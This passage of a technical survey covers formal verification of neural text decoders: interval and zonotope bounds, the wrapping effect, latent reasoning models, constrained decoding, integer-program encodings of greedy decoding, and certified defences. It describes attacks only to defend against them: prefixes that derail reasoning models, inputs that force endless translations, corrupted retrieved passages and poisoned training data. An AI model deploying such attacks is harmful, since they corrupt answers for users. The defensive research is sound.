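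For ReLU networks, these sets are exact. Each ReLU whose sign the bounds don't determine adds one binary factor, four continuous factors and three equations, so the description grows with the size of the network and the number of steps. Zhang and Xu limit this growth by capping the number of binary factors. They rank the undetermined ReLUs by the area of the triangle that would replace each one, keep those with the largest areas exact and relax the others. The result remains sound, and a higher cap never makes it less precise. They illustrate this trade-off over five steps on a network with only ten hidden neurons.

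For a text decoder, one could reserve the binary factors for the choice of token and relax everything else. A transformer would need some relaxation anyway, because attention multiplies varying quantities together, and a hybrid zonotope cannot represent these products exactly. The relaxed set could contain a few impossible combinations of z and token, but it would still keep the embeddings of different tokens separate.

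## What remains if one obstacle is removed?

A text decoder chooses each token with a discontinuous function, feeds it back as input, and has a large vocabulary. Attempts to verify models that lack one of these features show how much difficulty the other two cause.

### Feedback without selection

A recurrent network that classifies a sequence passes a real-valued hidden state from step to step and applies argmax only once, to its final scores. Until then there are no candidate tokens to branch on, so a verifier can unroll the network and propagate a single set through it. Relaxation errors still accumulate over the steps, as they do over the layers of a transformer.

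The LSTM and the GRU, the most common recurrent designs, multiply parts of their state by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the state is kept. The verifier therefore has to bound products of two varying quantities, as it does for attention. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) presented the first guaranteed bounds for such networks. It encloses each product between two planes, which it finds by gradient descent, and traces the resulting linear bounds back to the inputs.

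Ko and colleagues tested networks that read an MNIST image in 4, 7 or 14 pieces, one per step. They computed how far all pixels could change at once without changing the label, and compared this certified radius with the size of the change an attack needed. The table gives averages for networks with 32 hidden neurons.

| Steps | Plain network, certified | Plain network, attack | LSTM, certified | LSTM, attack |
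|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.256 | 0.0202 | 0.255 |
| 7 | 0.0131 | 0.242 | 0.0165 | 0.264 |
| 14 | 0.0083 | 0.289 | 0.0099 | 0.315 |

The attack needed slightly larger changes at 14 steps than at 4, so the longer networks were probably no more fragile. Yet the certified radius fell by half or more, and the attack's changes went from about 13 times the certified radius to more than 30 times. Computing the LSTM bounds for 1,000 images on 16 GPUs took about four hours with 4 steps and a day with 14.

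*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents Prover, which finds its planes faster. Prover fits a plane to sampled points of the product, computes the largest violation exactly, and shifts the plane by that amount to make it sound. It prepares five such planes for each bound and uses gradient descent to find the mixture that best helps the proof. When only the first of seven image pieces varied, Prover took an average of 348 seconds per image, compared with 2,160 for POPQORN, and certified larger changes.

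Sequence length remained the main problem. Prover certified 91 percent of correctly classified images at 4 steps but only 63 percent at 7, when every pixel could change by up to 0.01. Stacking three LSTM layers did not lower the share, which was 95 percent at 4 steps.

Splitting neurons' input ranges helps less as sequences grow. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) took cases where linear bounds had just failed and split the input range of selected neurons in two. For one size of tanh network, this made 30 of 50 failed proofs succeed at 8 steps, but only 4 of 50 at 32 steps. A fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the error when more steps have contributed to it.

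### The wrapping effect

Interval bounds have a further problem in recurrent networks. Even when every step is linear and shrinks the true set, the computed box can grow. This is the wrapping effect, and Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, illustrate it with a state of two numbers that each step updates as follows:

x′ = 0.6x + 0.6y,

y′ = -0.6x + 0.6y.

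This turns the point (x, y) by 45 degrees and multiplies its distance from zero by about 0.85. (The original example also adds a small input at every step.) Suppose x and y both start in [-1, 1], which gives a square. After one step the true set is a smaller square standing on its corner. The smallest upright box around it reaches from -1.2 to 1.2 in both directions, so the box is larger than the original square, and its corners contain states that the network cannot reach. The next step rotates those corners too, so the box around the result is larger still.

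| Steps | Largest true value of x | Largest value in the box |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 38 |

The interval calculation is exact for each single step. The error comes from drawing a new box after every step. If the verifier first combines two steps into one formula, it gets x″ = 0.72y and y″ = -0.72x, and the bound of 0.72 is exact. Linear bounds traced back to the input combine steps this way automatically, and zonotopes avoid the problem because they can rotate with the set. Both still lose precision at nonlinear functions.

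Xie and Alanwar show that wrapping depends on the kind of update as well as on the verifier. In Mamba, a recurrent design for language models, each number h in the state follows its own rule,

h′ = ah + u,

where a lies between 0 and 1, and the layer computes a and u from its input without using h. No rotation can occur, so once the verifier has intervals for a and u, the recurrence itself adds no error. In ten small film-review classifiers of this general kind, lengthening the text before the review from 256 to 4,096 tokens changed the looseness of interval bounds by factors of only 0.69 to 1.06. The looseness was large at every length, however. For tiny perturbations, the bounds overstated the possible loss in the winning label's lead by a factor of between 508 and 178,000.

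LSTMs and GRUs behaved very differently. When only one token varied, the radius that interval bounds certified for a token 16 positions from the end was at most 0.012 percent of the radius for the last token. At 128 positions from the end, interval bounds certified nothing. On most documents, zonotopes with 2,048 factors still certified a tenth of the last token's radius at 128 positions from the end for the GRU and at 512 for the LSTM.

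For Mamba-like networks, a proof can cover texts of unlimited length. Suppose the update is h′ = ah + u, with a in [0, 0.9] and u in [-1, 1]. If h is in [-10, 10], then h′ is at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 and at least -10. So h stays in this range, called an invariant, for any number of steps. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) uses invariants to reduce the verification of a recurrent network to a non-recurrent problem, but only up to a number of steps fixed in advance.

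Xie and Alanwar trained small networks to have tight invariants. One type classified 83.7 percent of reviews correctly. For 72.2 percent of reviews, Xie and Alanwar proved that replacing words with listed synonyms could never change the label, however many times a given passage of other text was repeated before the review. But the training limited the networks' memory, and after 4,096 neutral words they retained no detectable trace of a review. A text decoder that lost its prompt this way would be of little use for long texts.

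All of these networks are small classifiers that read a given sequence. Their results suggest that feedback is hard to verify even without a jump. A text decoder has one advantage over them when the bounds leave a single candidate token. It then feeds back one known embedding, so the looseness in that step's logits goes no further, whereas a real-valued state passes its looseness on at every step.

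### Reasoning in continuous vectors

Some language models now use this kind of feedback too. A reasoning model normally writes out its intermediate steps as tokens. Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, skips the choice of token during this phase. It feeds the transformer's last hidden vector h back as the next input, in place of a token's embedding. After a fixed number of these "continuous thoughts", it returns to ordinary decoding and writes the answer.

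Several successors vary the connection. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes Coconut and a related method, CODI, with one equation,

next input = g(h),

where g either leaves h unchanged or is a small learned network. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026), in *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, use a learned projector in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

The reasoning phase no longer has a jump or branching for a verifier to handle. In the toy decoder, joining the embeddings 1 and -1 failed because the interval between them included e = 0, which no token has. *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) points to methods that feed back mixtures of embeddings, which match no single token but still support coherent reasoning. In such a model, e = 0 could be a real input, and an unsafe result there would be a real violation.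 A proof that used softmax-weighted embeddings would also apply to the deployed program, because it computes the same mixtures.

Depth becomes the main obstacle. Hao and colleagues' method needs n + 1 passes through the transformer for n thoughts. With GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, six thoughts require 84 layers in sequence before the first answer token. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, give about ten thoughts as typical, which would mean 132 layers. The transformer verifiers described earlier reached six layers. Coconut normalises each hidden vector before feeding it back, which limits how large its entries can become. A verifier could use this limit to stop its bounds from growing indefinitely, but a set containing every normalised vector would probably be too wide to prove much.

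No published work seems to have computed sound bounds for a model of this kind, and some of the properties one might want to prove are false. Chen and colleagues searched for five tokens to put before a mathematics question that would make the model answer it wrongly. CODI's accuracy fell from 56 to 4 percent, while the ordinary language model it was built on, which writes its reasoning in tokens, fell from 41 to 25 percent. These results rule out any general proof that such prefixes are harmless, but they don't measure how large a region a verifier could certify, because the attacks add tokens instead of moving a vector within a small region.

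### Selection without feedback

A parallel text decoder computes the logits for all T positions in one pass and takes a separate argmax at each:

yᵢ = argmax ℓᵢ(v), with ℓᵢ = fᵢ(z), for i = 1, …, T.

The jumps remain, but the decoder no longer feeds chosen tokens back into the network. One round of bound propagation therefore gives a set of candidate tokens for every position, and a large set at one position does not loosen the bounds at any other.

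With two candidates at each of 20 positions, about a million texts are possible, as in the earlier example of a decoder with feedback. But here the verifier propagates bounds once and stores 40 candidates, instead of bounding the logits for every prefix. If a word is a single token, the verifier can prove that it never appears just by checking that none of the 20 candidate sets contains that token.

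The combinations matter again if the property is a classifier's verdict on the whole text. If the classifier only adds up one score per word, the verifier can add the worst candidate's score at each position, which covers all million texts in 20 small comparisons. With attention or recurrence, the worst word at one position may depend on the word at another.

Research on synonym substitution addresses nearly the same problem because it also allows a short list of words at each position. Xie and Alanwar join the words at each position by drawing a box around the embeddings of the original word and up to eight similar ones, which covers every combination. With ordinary training, their classifiers could not be certified on any document this way. The 72.2 percent above came from a network trained for certification. Candidates from a decoder could be even harder to handle, because two tokens with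 similar logits may not have similar meanings or nearby embeddings.

A verifier that treats the positions separately also includes texts that the decoder never produces. As with branches, it could rule out many of these by recording which values of z allow each candidate. That makes parallel decoders a promising target, at least when z lies on a line segment, but there seems to be no published proof for one.

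### Masked diffusion models

A purely parallel decoder chooses each word without access to the other choices, so it can mix parts of two different phrasings. Masked diffusion language models reduce this problem by starting from a text of blank positions, called masks, and filling them in over several rounds, each based on the current draft. In *DualDiffusion* (2026), a fast model fills in tokens over several steps, and a more accurate one then checks the draft. In one version of the method, a position becomes a mask again if the accurate model's highest token probability there is below a threshold, and a later round refills it.

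This brings back feedback, though with fewer rounds if each round fills many positions. It also adds a second kind of jump, because a tiny change in a probability can decide whether a position keeps its token. Suppose the bounds leave two candidate tokens at each of five positions and do not determine whether each position passes the threshold. Each position then has three possible outcomes (either token or a mask), so the next round could start from 3⁵ = 243 different drafts, compared with 32 if every position kept its token.

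Masking can also reduce the number of branches. If two drafts differ at only one position and that position is masked in both, they become identical. If the next round depends only on z and the current draft, the verifier can then merge the two branches exactly, as it can for a decoder that uses only its last k tokens. How often this would happen is unknown, because nobody seems to have applied bound propagation to a masked diffusion model.

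### Selection from fewer tokens

Programs that need text in a strict format, such as a number or a database query, often disable every token that would break the format. Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026), in *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, describe this as adding a mask to the logits, with 0 for each permitted token and -∞ for each disabled one. Greedy decoding then takes the highest permitted logit. (This kind of mask has nothing to do with the blanks in a diffusion model.)

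If the format permits only a digit or the end of the text, a step has at most 11 candidates, however loose the bounds are. The output still jumps from one token to another, and each chosen token still feeds into the next step, but each step can create far fewer branches.

The verifier can't simply delete the disabled tokens from the candidate set it had before. In the toy decoder that set was {A, B}, because A always scores higher than C and D. Suppose a mask disables A. Deleting A leaves {B}, but B's lead over D is

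B - D = (0.8 - 0.5z) - (0.6 + 0.5z) = 0.2 - z,

so the constrained decoder emits D whenever z is above 0.2. The correct set is {B, D}. The verifier therefore has to compute the candidate set again from the permitted tokens alone. A mask thus limits the size of a candidate set, but it can also let in tokens that were impossible before.

It can also cause dead ends. Iturbide and colleagues asked GPT-2 for a number between 0 and 1, kept the 200 highest-scoring tokens at each step, and then disabled those that did not fit the format. With random sampling, the program had a 43 percent chance of reaching a point where no token was left. After "0.7", for example, none of the 200 was permitted. A proof about such a system must show that dead ends cannot occur or specify what happens at them. The cut-off at 200 adds another jump, since a small change in z can move a token in or out of the list. Without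 a cut-off, greedy decoding has a token to emit whenever the format allows a continuation.

A proof obtained this way holds only for the decoder with its mask. If the mask disables a forbidden token, proving that the token never appears requires no bounds, but the same network without the mask may still emit it. The mask also cannot guarantee properties that the format does not express, such as whether a permitted number is correct.

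Iturbide and colleagues analysed constrained versions of real language models by following every permitted token with non-zero probability. They asked the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for a number between -1 and 1 and searched texts of up to four tokens. When restricted to its more probable tokens, the model never produced a negative number. Their method examines one fixed prompt at a time, so it needs no bounds on the logits and proves nothing about nearby inputs. Combining a mask that limits the permitted tokens with bounds over an input region seems feasible for short outputs, but there appears to be no published example.

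## Can greedy decoding be verified exactly?

A solver can verify greedy decoding exactly if the decoder is built from ReLU layers and has a maximum number of steps. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019) expressed the network, the argmax and the feedback as a single mixed-integer program. Such a program maximises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers, here 0 or 1. Given enough time, a solver either finds the optimum or shows that no solution exists, so the verifier is complete.

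Wang and colleagues wanted to bound the length of the text by proving that, for every input in a region, the decoder emits the end marker among its first K tokens. They worried mainly about attackers submitting inputs that make an online service write endlessly and waste computation.

### ReLU and argmax as linear constraints

For a ReLU, the program needs bounds l and u on the input a, which interval arithmetic can supply. Suppose l is negative and u is positive. The output b and a binary variable d then satisfy

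b ≥ 0, b ≥ a,

b ≤ u·d, b ≤ a - l(1 - d).

If d = 1, the constraints force b to equal a, which requires a ≥ 0. If d = 0, they force b to equal 0, which requires a ≤ 0. The constants u and l are large enough to switch a constraint off when it should not apply, which is why this is called a big-M encoding. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) had already used it for networks without feedback.

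Wang and colleagues extended the technique to argmax. They add a variable m for the highest logit and one binary δ(v) for each token v, which is 1 if the decoder emits v. Let L(v) be a lower bound on the logit ℓ(v), and let U be the largest upper bound on any logit. The constraints for every v are

m ≥ ℓ(v),

m ≤ ℓ(v) + (U - L(v))(1 - δ(v)),

and the binaries must sum to 1.

Take the toy decoder without token D, and let C be the end marker. As before, A = 1 + 0.5z, B = 0.8 - 0.5z and C = 0.2z, with z in [-1, 1]. Their lower bounds are 0.5, 0.3 and -0.2, and the largest upper bound is 1.5. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the constraints are

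m ≥ A, m ≥ B, m ≥ C,

m ≤ A + 1.0(1 - δ(A)),

m ≤ B + 1.2(1 - δ(B)),

m ≤ C + 1.7(1 - δ(C)),

δ(A) + δ(B) + δ(C) = 1.

At z = 0 the logits are 1, 0.8 and 0. Setting δ(A) = 1 gives m ≤ 1 and m ≥ 1, so m = 1, and the other two upper limits (2 and 1.7) have no effect. Setting δ(B) = 1 would require m ≤ 0.8 and m ≥ 1, which is impossible. The only solution therefore marks A, the token that the decoder emits. At an exact tie the constraints allow either token, so the analysis is sound under any tie-breaking rule, but it can include a text that the decoder's rule would exclude.

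### Feedback and the length property

The next input is the sum of the binaries multiplied by the embeddings:

e = δ(A)e(A) + δ(B)e(B) + δ(C)e(C).

Exactly one binary is 1, so the sum equals the embedding of the chosen token. The sum is linear in the binaries because the embedding table is constant. If tokens A, B and C have embeddings 1, -1 and 2, then e = δ(A) - δ(B) + 2δ(C).

The ReLUs and the argmax of the next step need bounds on their inputs. Wang and colleagues bound each coordinate of e by its smallest and largest values over the embeddings in the vocabulary, which gives [-1, 2] here. They bound the hidden state by propagating intervals through the recurrent network. They repeat the constraints for each of the K steps, so one program describes the whole decoding process.

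To express the property, let the lead at step t be the highest logit among the other tokens minus the end marker's logit. The program maximises

q, subject to q ≤ leadₜ for t = 1, …, K,

so that q ends up equal to the smallest of the K leads. (Finding the highest logit among the other tokens takes a second set of binaries.) If the optimum is positive, some input makes the end marker lose at every one of the K steps. The text is then longer than K tokens, and the solver returns that input as a counterexample. If the optimum is negative, the end marker wins within K steps for every input, which proves the property. An optimum of exactly 0 means a tie.

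For the toy decoder with K = 1, the optimum is 1.5. It occurs at z = -1, where B leads the end marker by 1.5, so the text is sometimes longer than one token. Now let K = 2 and suppose that the lead over the end marker at the second step is 0.5 - |e|, with |e| written as ReLU(e) + ReLU(-e). This lead is -0.5 after either A or B, so the optimum is -0.5 and every text ends within two tokens.

The same constraints can be used to check other properties. To test whether a forbidden token can appear, one could require its binary variables to sum to at least 1 over the K steps and check whether the program still has a solution. The inputs to a ReLU classifier run on the finished text are also sums of binary variables times embeddings, so one could add its layers to the same program.

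### Relaxing the binaries and branching on them

A solver usually starts by letting every binary take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program it can solve quickly. With fractional binaries, however, the next input becomes a convex mixture of embeddings. At z = 0, δ(A) = δ(B) = 0.5 satisfies all the constraints if m is between 1 and 1.4. The second step then receives e = 0, where the lead is 0.5. The relaxed optimum for K = 2 is therefore 0.5, which leaves the question open, just as joining the two embeddings did.

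The solver next branches on a binary:

- With δ(B) = 1, the other binaries must be 0. The next input is -1 and the second lead is -0.5.
- With δ(B) = 0, δ(A) and δ(C) sum to 1. The next input is a mixture of 1 and 2, and the second lead is at most -0.5.

Both upper bounds are negative, so one branching proves the property. The second branch still allows mixtures of A and C, but the solver doesn't have to separate them, because no mixture violates the property. It can discard a large group of texts in the same way, without examining each one.

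Branching also preserves the condition under which the decoder emits each token. When δ(B) = 1, the constraints m ≥ A and m ≤ B require B ≥ A, which restricts z to at most -0.2. A verifier that splits by hand has to record this condition. Here the condition applies automatically because z remains a variable of the program at every later step.

The amount of branching a solver needs depends partly on the constants. At z = 0, the relaxed constraints limit δ(B) to 5/6. If looser bounds raised the constant for B from 1.2 to 120, δ(B) could reach 0.998, and the relaxation would place almost no restriction on which token is selected. In a recurrent decoder, interval bounds on the hidden state tend to widen with each step, so the constants grow and the relaxation weakens as the text gets longer. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* notes that performance depends on the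 quality of both the encoding and the solver, because solving such programs is NP-hard.

### Captions of one to three digits

Wang and colleagues tested the method on images of one to three handwritten MNIST digits, placed side by side on a 28-by-112-pixel canvas. The model had to list the digits from left to right. A four-layer convolutional network turned the image into a vector, and a recurrent decoder with ReLU activations generated the caption. The decoder's hidden state and embeddings each had 32 entries. The model captioned 91.2 percent of the test images correctly.

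Wang and colleagues used SCIP, a general-purpose solver, to try to prove that no small change to an image's pixels could make the caption longer than the correct one. They set a limit of 30 minutes per image. When the permitted change was small, SCIP proved that no attack could succeed. As the permitted change grew, SCIP ran out of time on more and more images. A gradient-based search found counterexamples for some of these, but a large share remained undecided.

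The search found no counterexamples for 100 images when each pixel, on a scale from -1 to 1, could change by up to 0.01. With a limit of 0.1, it found an altered image of the digits 6 and 1 that the model read as 6, 1, 1. With a limit of 0.25, it found an altered image of a single 3 that the model read as 3, 3, 5, 3.

Token selection was probably not the main cause of the timeouts. With ten digits and an end marker, four steps allow at most 11⁴ = 14,641 sequences, few enough for a program to try one by one. The decoder adds 32 ReLUs per step, and the image network, which processes 3,136 pixels, probably adds many more. An exact verifier must handle these ReLUs even if the decoder emits only one token.

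### Larger models that were only attacked

Wang and colleagues did not verify the two larger models in their paper. The first, Show-and-Tell, writes captions for photographs. They searched for changes to 500 photographs that would produce long captions, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.5, a quarter of its range. The longest caption in the training data had 20 words, and the search found only one longer than that, with 25 words. They attribute the lack of long captions partly to the model's strong bias towards captions like those it was trained on. Longer captions may still be possible, because the search does not prove an upper limit.

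The property is often false for the second model, which translates German into English. After random word substitutions in one six-token input, the model produced a translation of 312 tokens. When the attack could change some of the input's embeddings freely, instead of choosing real words, it always produced translations of more than 500 tokens. Many of the long translations repeat one word until they reach the limit.

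Both models use LSTMs, whose gates apply smooth, curved functions. Linear constraints and binary variables can represent a ReLU exactly but can only approximate these functions. The result for digit captions therefore shows that complete verification is possible despite the discontinuity of argmax and the feedback of tokens, but it doesn't extend directly to decoders with other kinds of layers. It also assumes exact real arithmetic, as does MIPVerify, and Jia and Rinard found false certificates from MIPVerify.

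A large vocabulary also makes exact verification harder. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so 100 steps would need about 5 million binary variables to mark the chosen tokens. Bound propagation could remove most of them in advance, because the verifier can set a token's variable to 0 once the token leaves the candidate set. If two candidates remained at each step, 200 variables would be enough, but they would still allow 2¹⁰⁰ texts.

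### Later exact verifiers

Later exact methods mostly cover networks that do not feed tokens back. A close parallel is RNSVerify, which appeared in the same year as the work on digit captions. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes how it unrolls recurrent ReLU controllers and passes them to a mixed-integer solver. Its developers compared two ways to unroll and found "input on demand" consistently faster than "input on start" because it needs fewer variables and constraints.

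Linear constraints can't exactly express the products in a transformer's attention or its softmax. In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao et al. (2022) replace the softmax with sparsemax, a similar function made of linear pieces, and verify the resulting transformers exactly. Their models are single-pass classifiers, and their proofs don't apply to transformers that use softmax. Liu and colleagues note that the method has to solve an optimization problem with quadratic constraints and scales less well than linear bounds.

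Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combine true-or-false reasoning with arithmetic. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses an SMT solver to check small circuits extracted from transformers, for example to prove that a circuit makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program on every input in a stated domain. The paper explicitly excludes end-to-end verification of arbitrary language models.

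### Larger decoders with incomplete proofs

*STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) verifies what appears to be the largest decoder with token feedback that anyone has verified over an input region. The model reads words in photographs, such as street signs. The method uses DeepPoly's linear bounds, so it is sound but not complete. The model has about 500,000 parameters and chooses among 42 characters and special symbols. At each step, an LSTM receives the previous character and a weighted average of the image features.

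Shao and colleagues require the text to stay the same for every permitted change to the image. Any change of character before the end marker breaks this requirement, so a proof must leave a single candidate at every step. This makes selection easier to handle because the verifier never has to branch, but it also can't prove a broader property that several different texts satisfy.

Shao and colleagues compared this decoder with two small parallel text decoders, which predict all characters without feeding any back. One is a transformer, and the other is a CTC decoder, which deletes repeated characters and blanks from its raw output, so that "ff-l-yy" becomes "fly". The table gives the share of correctly read images that they certified when every pixel can change by up to ε, averaged over six datasets with 200 images each.

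| Decoder | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.005 | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with feedback | 90.7% | 59.8% | 29.3% | 92 s |
| CTC, no feedback | 96.8% | 72.7% | 39.5% | 49 s |
| Transformer, no feedback | 96.9% | 71.2% | 55.4% | 14 s |

The decoder with feedback does worst in every column, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feeding characters back, because this decoder has two LSTM layers while the CTC model has one and the transformer has none. Shao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to these layers. The certified share for the decoder with feedback fell sharply on words longer than nine characters, and the method struggled to certify words of eleven or more. The transformer lost less on long words because its depth does not grow with the text. However, it was sensitive to extra layers, and going from five layers to six lowered its certified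 share at ε = 0.005 from 55.4 to 43.3 percent.

The CTC decoder allows several candidates at a position, since some changes to the raw output leave the final text unchanged. The verifier computes a candidate set for each position. If a set has more than three members, at least one of them would change the text, so the proof fails. Otherwise the verifier checks every combination of candidates. The sets usually grew dramatically from one position to the next as the LSTM's bounds loosened, and most failed proofs failed because a set had more than three candidates. Shao and colleagues suggest that future work add branch and bound, the search that complete verifiers use.

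In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed a larger model, GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. They represent sets with polynomials, which keep the products in attention exact. To get through all the layers, they replace the network with its linear approximation at the original input and add a term for the error. They estimate this error from samples and, for GPT-2, double the estimate as a safety factor. Their attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a small version of BERT. However, samples can miss the largest error, so these end-to-end results are not strictly sound. They also cover only a single pass through the model, before any generated token is fed back as input.

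Branch and bound over tokens has been applied to models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, but only for one fixed prompt at a time. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) use it in *BEAVER* to bound the probability that a sampled response meets a requirement. They need no relaxation because the prompt is fixed. They argue that existing network verifiers cannot handle random choice, sequential unrolling and decoding logic together. The integer program for digit captions handles unrolling and greedy selection, though on a far smaller model. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) and *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) also start from individual inputs and analyse the texts that sampling could produce. Under greedy decoding, running the decoder once on a fixed prompt would show whether the response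 meets the requirement.

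## When can every possible output be listed?

If the candidate sets stay small, a verifier can follow every branch to its end and check each resulting text. Two certificates for real language models handle argmax and feedback this way. They limit how many votes, or how much summed probability, an attacker can control, but they don't propagate a region of latent vectors through the network. So only their handling of branches carries over to a decoder with a latent input region.

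### A decoder with a fallback token

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence for language models that answer questions using retrieved documents, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search engine returns k passages, and an attacker may have inserted k′ of them. The inserted passages can contain any text, so the set of possible inputs is infinite. RobustRAG keeps the set of possible outputs finite by changing how the decoder picks tokens.

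At each step, the model computes next-token probabilities separately for each passage, given the question, that passage and the text so far. The decoder adds up each token's probabilities across passages. If the highest sum exceeds the second highest by more than a threshold η, the decoder emits the top token. Otherwise it emits the token the model would choose without any passage.

The certificate uses only the k - k′ passages that the attacker did not write. Let g be the top token's lead in their summed probabilities. A corrupted passage adds between 0 and 1 to any token's sum, so k′ of them can change a lead by at most k′. This gives four cases:

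- If g > η + k′, the lead stays above η, so the decoder must emit the top token.
- If g is at most η + k′ but more than |η - k′|, the decoder may emit the top token or the fallback, but no other token.
- If g ≤ η - k′, no token can lead by more than η, so the decoder must emit the fallback.
- If g ≤ k′ - η, the attacker may be able to push some other token far enough ahead to win. The proof fails, and the certified score is 0.

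With one corrupted passage, the threshold determines which cases can occur (leaving aside exact ties):

| Outcome of a step | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token certain | g > 1 | g > 2 | g > 5 |
| Top token or fallback | never | g ≤ 2 | 3 < g ≤ 5 |
| Fallback certain | never | never | g ≤ 3 |
| Proof fails | g ≤ 1 | never | never |

At η = 0, either the list contains a single text or the proof fails. At η = 1, the proof holds at every step, but each small lead can split the branch. At η = 4, only leads between 3 and 5 can split it.

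Take η = 4, nine clean passages and a made-up biography of three tokens. The tree might look like this:

```
start
└── Ada          g = 7.8, top token certain
    ├── wrote    g = 4.2, top token possible
    │   └── a    g = 2.1, fallback certain
    └── was      g = 4.2, fallback possible
        └── born g = 6.0, top token certain
```

Whatever the attacker writes, the decoder outputs either "Ada wrote a" or "Ada was born". The attacker can influence which branch the decoder takes, but can't change the fallback on a given branch, because the model computes the fallback from only the question and the prefix. The certified score is the lower of the two texts' scores.

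### Certified scores and sampled lists

Xiang and colleagues tested this with ten passages, one of them corrupted. They used 100 questions each from RealtimeQA (current events) and Natural Questions, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. A language model graded each of 50 biographies from 0 to 100. The "no retrieval" column shows the model's scores without any passages.

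| Model and task | η | Score without attack | Certified score | No retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | 0 | 62.0 | 37.0 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 0 | 62.0 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| Mistral-7B, biographies | 4 | 63.4 | 51.2 | 59.4 |
| Mistral-7B, biographies | 1 | 71.2 | 45.6 (sampled) | 59.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, RealtimeQA | 0 | 61.0 | 31.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0 | 53.0 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
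| Llama-2-7B, biographies | 4 | 62.4 | 41.6 | 19.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, biographies | 1 | 70.6 | 38.8 (sampled) | 19.6 |

Ordinary RAG has no certified score, because one corrupted passage can control the whole answer. A model that ignores retrieval is immune to corrupted passages, so its ordinary score is also guaranteed. Compared with that score, the certificate adds a great deal for Llama and for current events, but nothing for Mistral on Natural Questions or biographies.

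The scores marked "sampled" are not guarantees. When a tree produced more than about 1,000 responses, grading them all became impractical, so in some experiments Xiang and colleagues graded a random 100 and took the lowest score. The true minimum may be lower. If a list of 1,000 texts has a single worst one, a random sample of 100 misses it nine times out of ten. Even if one text in a hundred is equally bad, the sample misses them all about 37 percent of the time. An attacker does not choose at random, and may be able to steer the decoder to a text the sample missed.

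A second version of RobustRAG remains sound when there are too many possible outputs to list. It has the model answer once per passage, extracts keywords from the answers, and has the model write a final answer from the keywords that occur often enough. An attacker can decide whether keywords just below the cut-off are included, so the certification procedure runs the model once on every subset of these borderline keywords. If there are more than 15 of them, and so over 32,768 subsets, it returns a score of 0, which may be lower than necessary but is still a valid guarantee. For biographies, this version certified scores of 46.6 with Mistral and 46.4 with Llama.

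### Why a certificate for one token is not enough

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) considers an attacker who alters a model's training data. The defense splits the data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and chooses every token by a vote among the models. An altered example affects only the model trained on its shard, but the paper assumes that, in the worst case, one such example gives the attacker full control of that model's votes. Each vote the attacker controls can cut the leading token's margin by two, because that token loses a vote and a rival gains one. A margin of at least 2k + 1 votes is therefore safe against k altered examples.

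This rule comes from Deep Partition Aggregation, an existing defence for classifiers. Ghitu and Wicker point out that applying it to each token separately is unsound. Suppose 20 models vote on a laboratory instruction. For the first word, 11 choose "Add", 8 choose "Pipette" and 1 chooses "Weigh". After "Add", all 20 choose "2.3". The second vote, taken alone, looks safe against nine altered examples, but two are enough to make "Pipette" the first word. The models then vote on the second word after a different prefix, so the 20 to 0 vote after "Add" provides no guarantee about the new text.

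They solve this by taking the smallest radius along the path. A token's radius is the smallest number of altered examples that could change it, given the original prefix. In the two-word text, the radius is 2 for the first word and at least 10 for the second, so altering one example cannot change either word.

The rule is correct, but the printed proof does not establish it. The proof starts from the observation that an attacker who alters enough examples to change the weakest token can change the text, and concludes that every attack must alter at least that many. The observation shows only that this number may be enough, but the proof must show that no smaller number is enough. An argument about the first changed token fills the gap. Suppose an attack that alters fewer examples than the smallest radius changes the text, and let j be the first position where the text differs. All earlier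 tokens are the same, so the vote at j follows the original prefix, which is the condition under which the radius at j was computed. The attack is smaller than that radius, so it cannot change the token at j, which contradicts the choice of j.

### Ruling out a particular phrase

Ghitu and Wicker call a text stable if an attacker cannot change any of its tokens, and valid if the attacker cannot produce a specified harmful output. A text can be valid without being stable. For example, an attacker who can only change the first word of a cleaning tip from "You" to "To" breaks stability but not validity. Validity would fail if the attacker could make the tip recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

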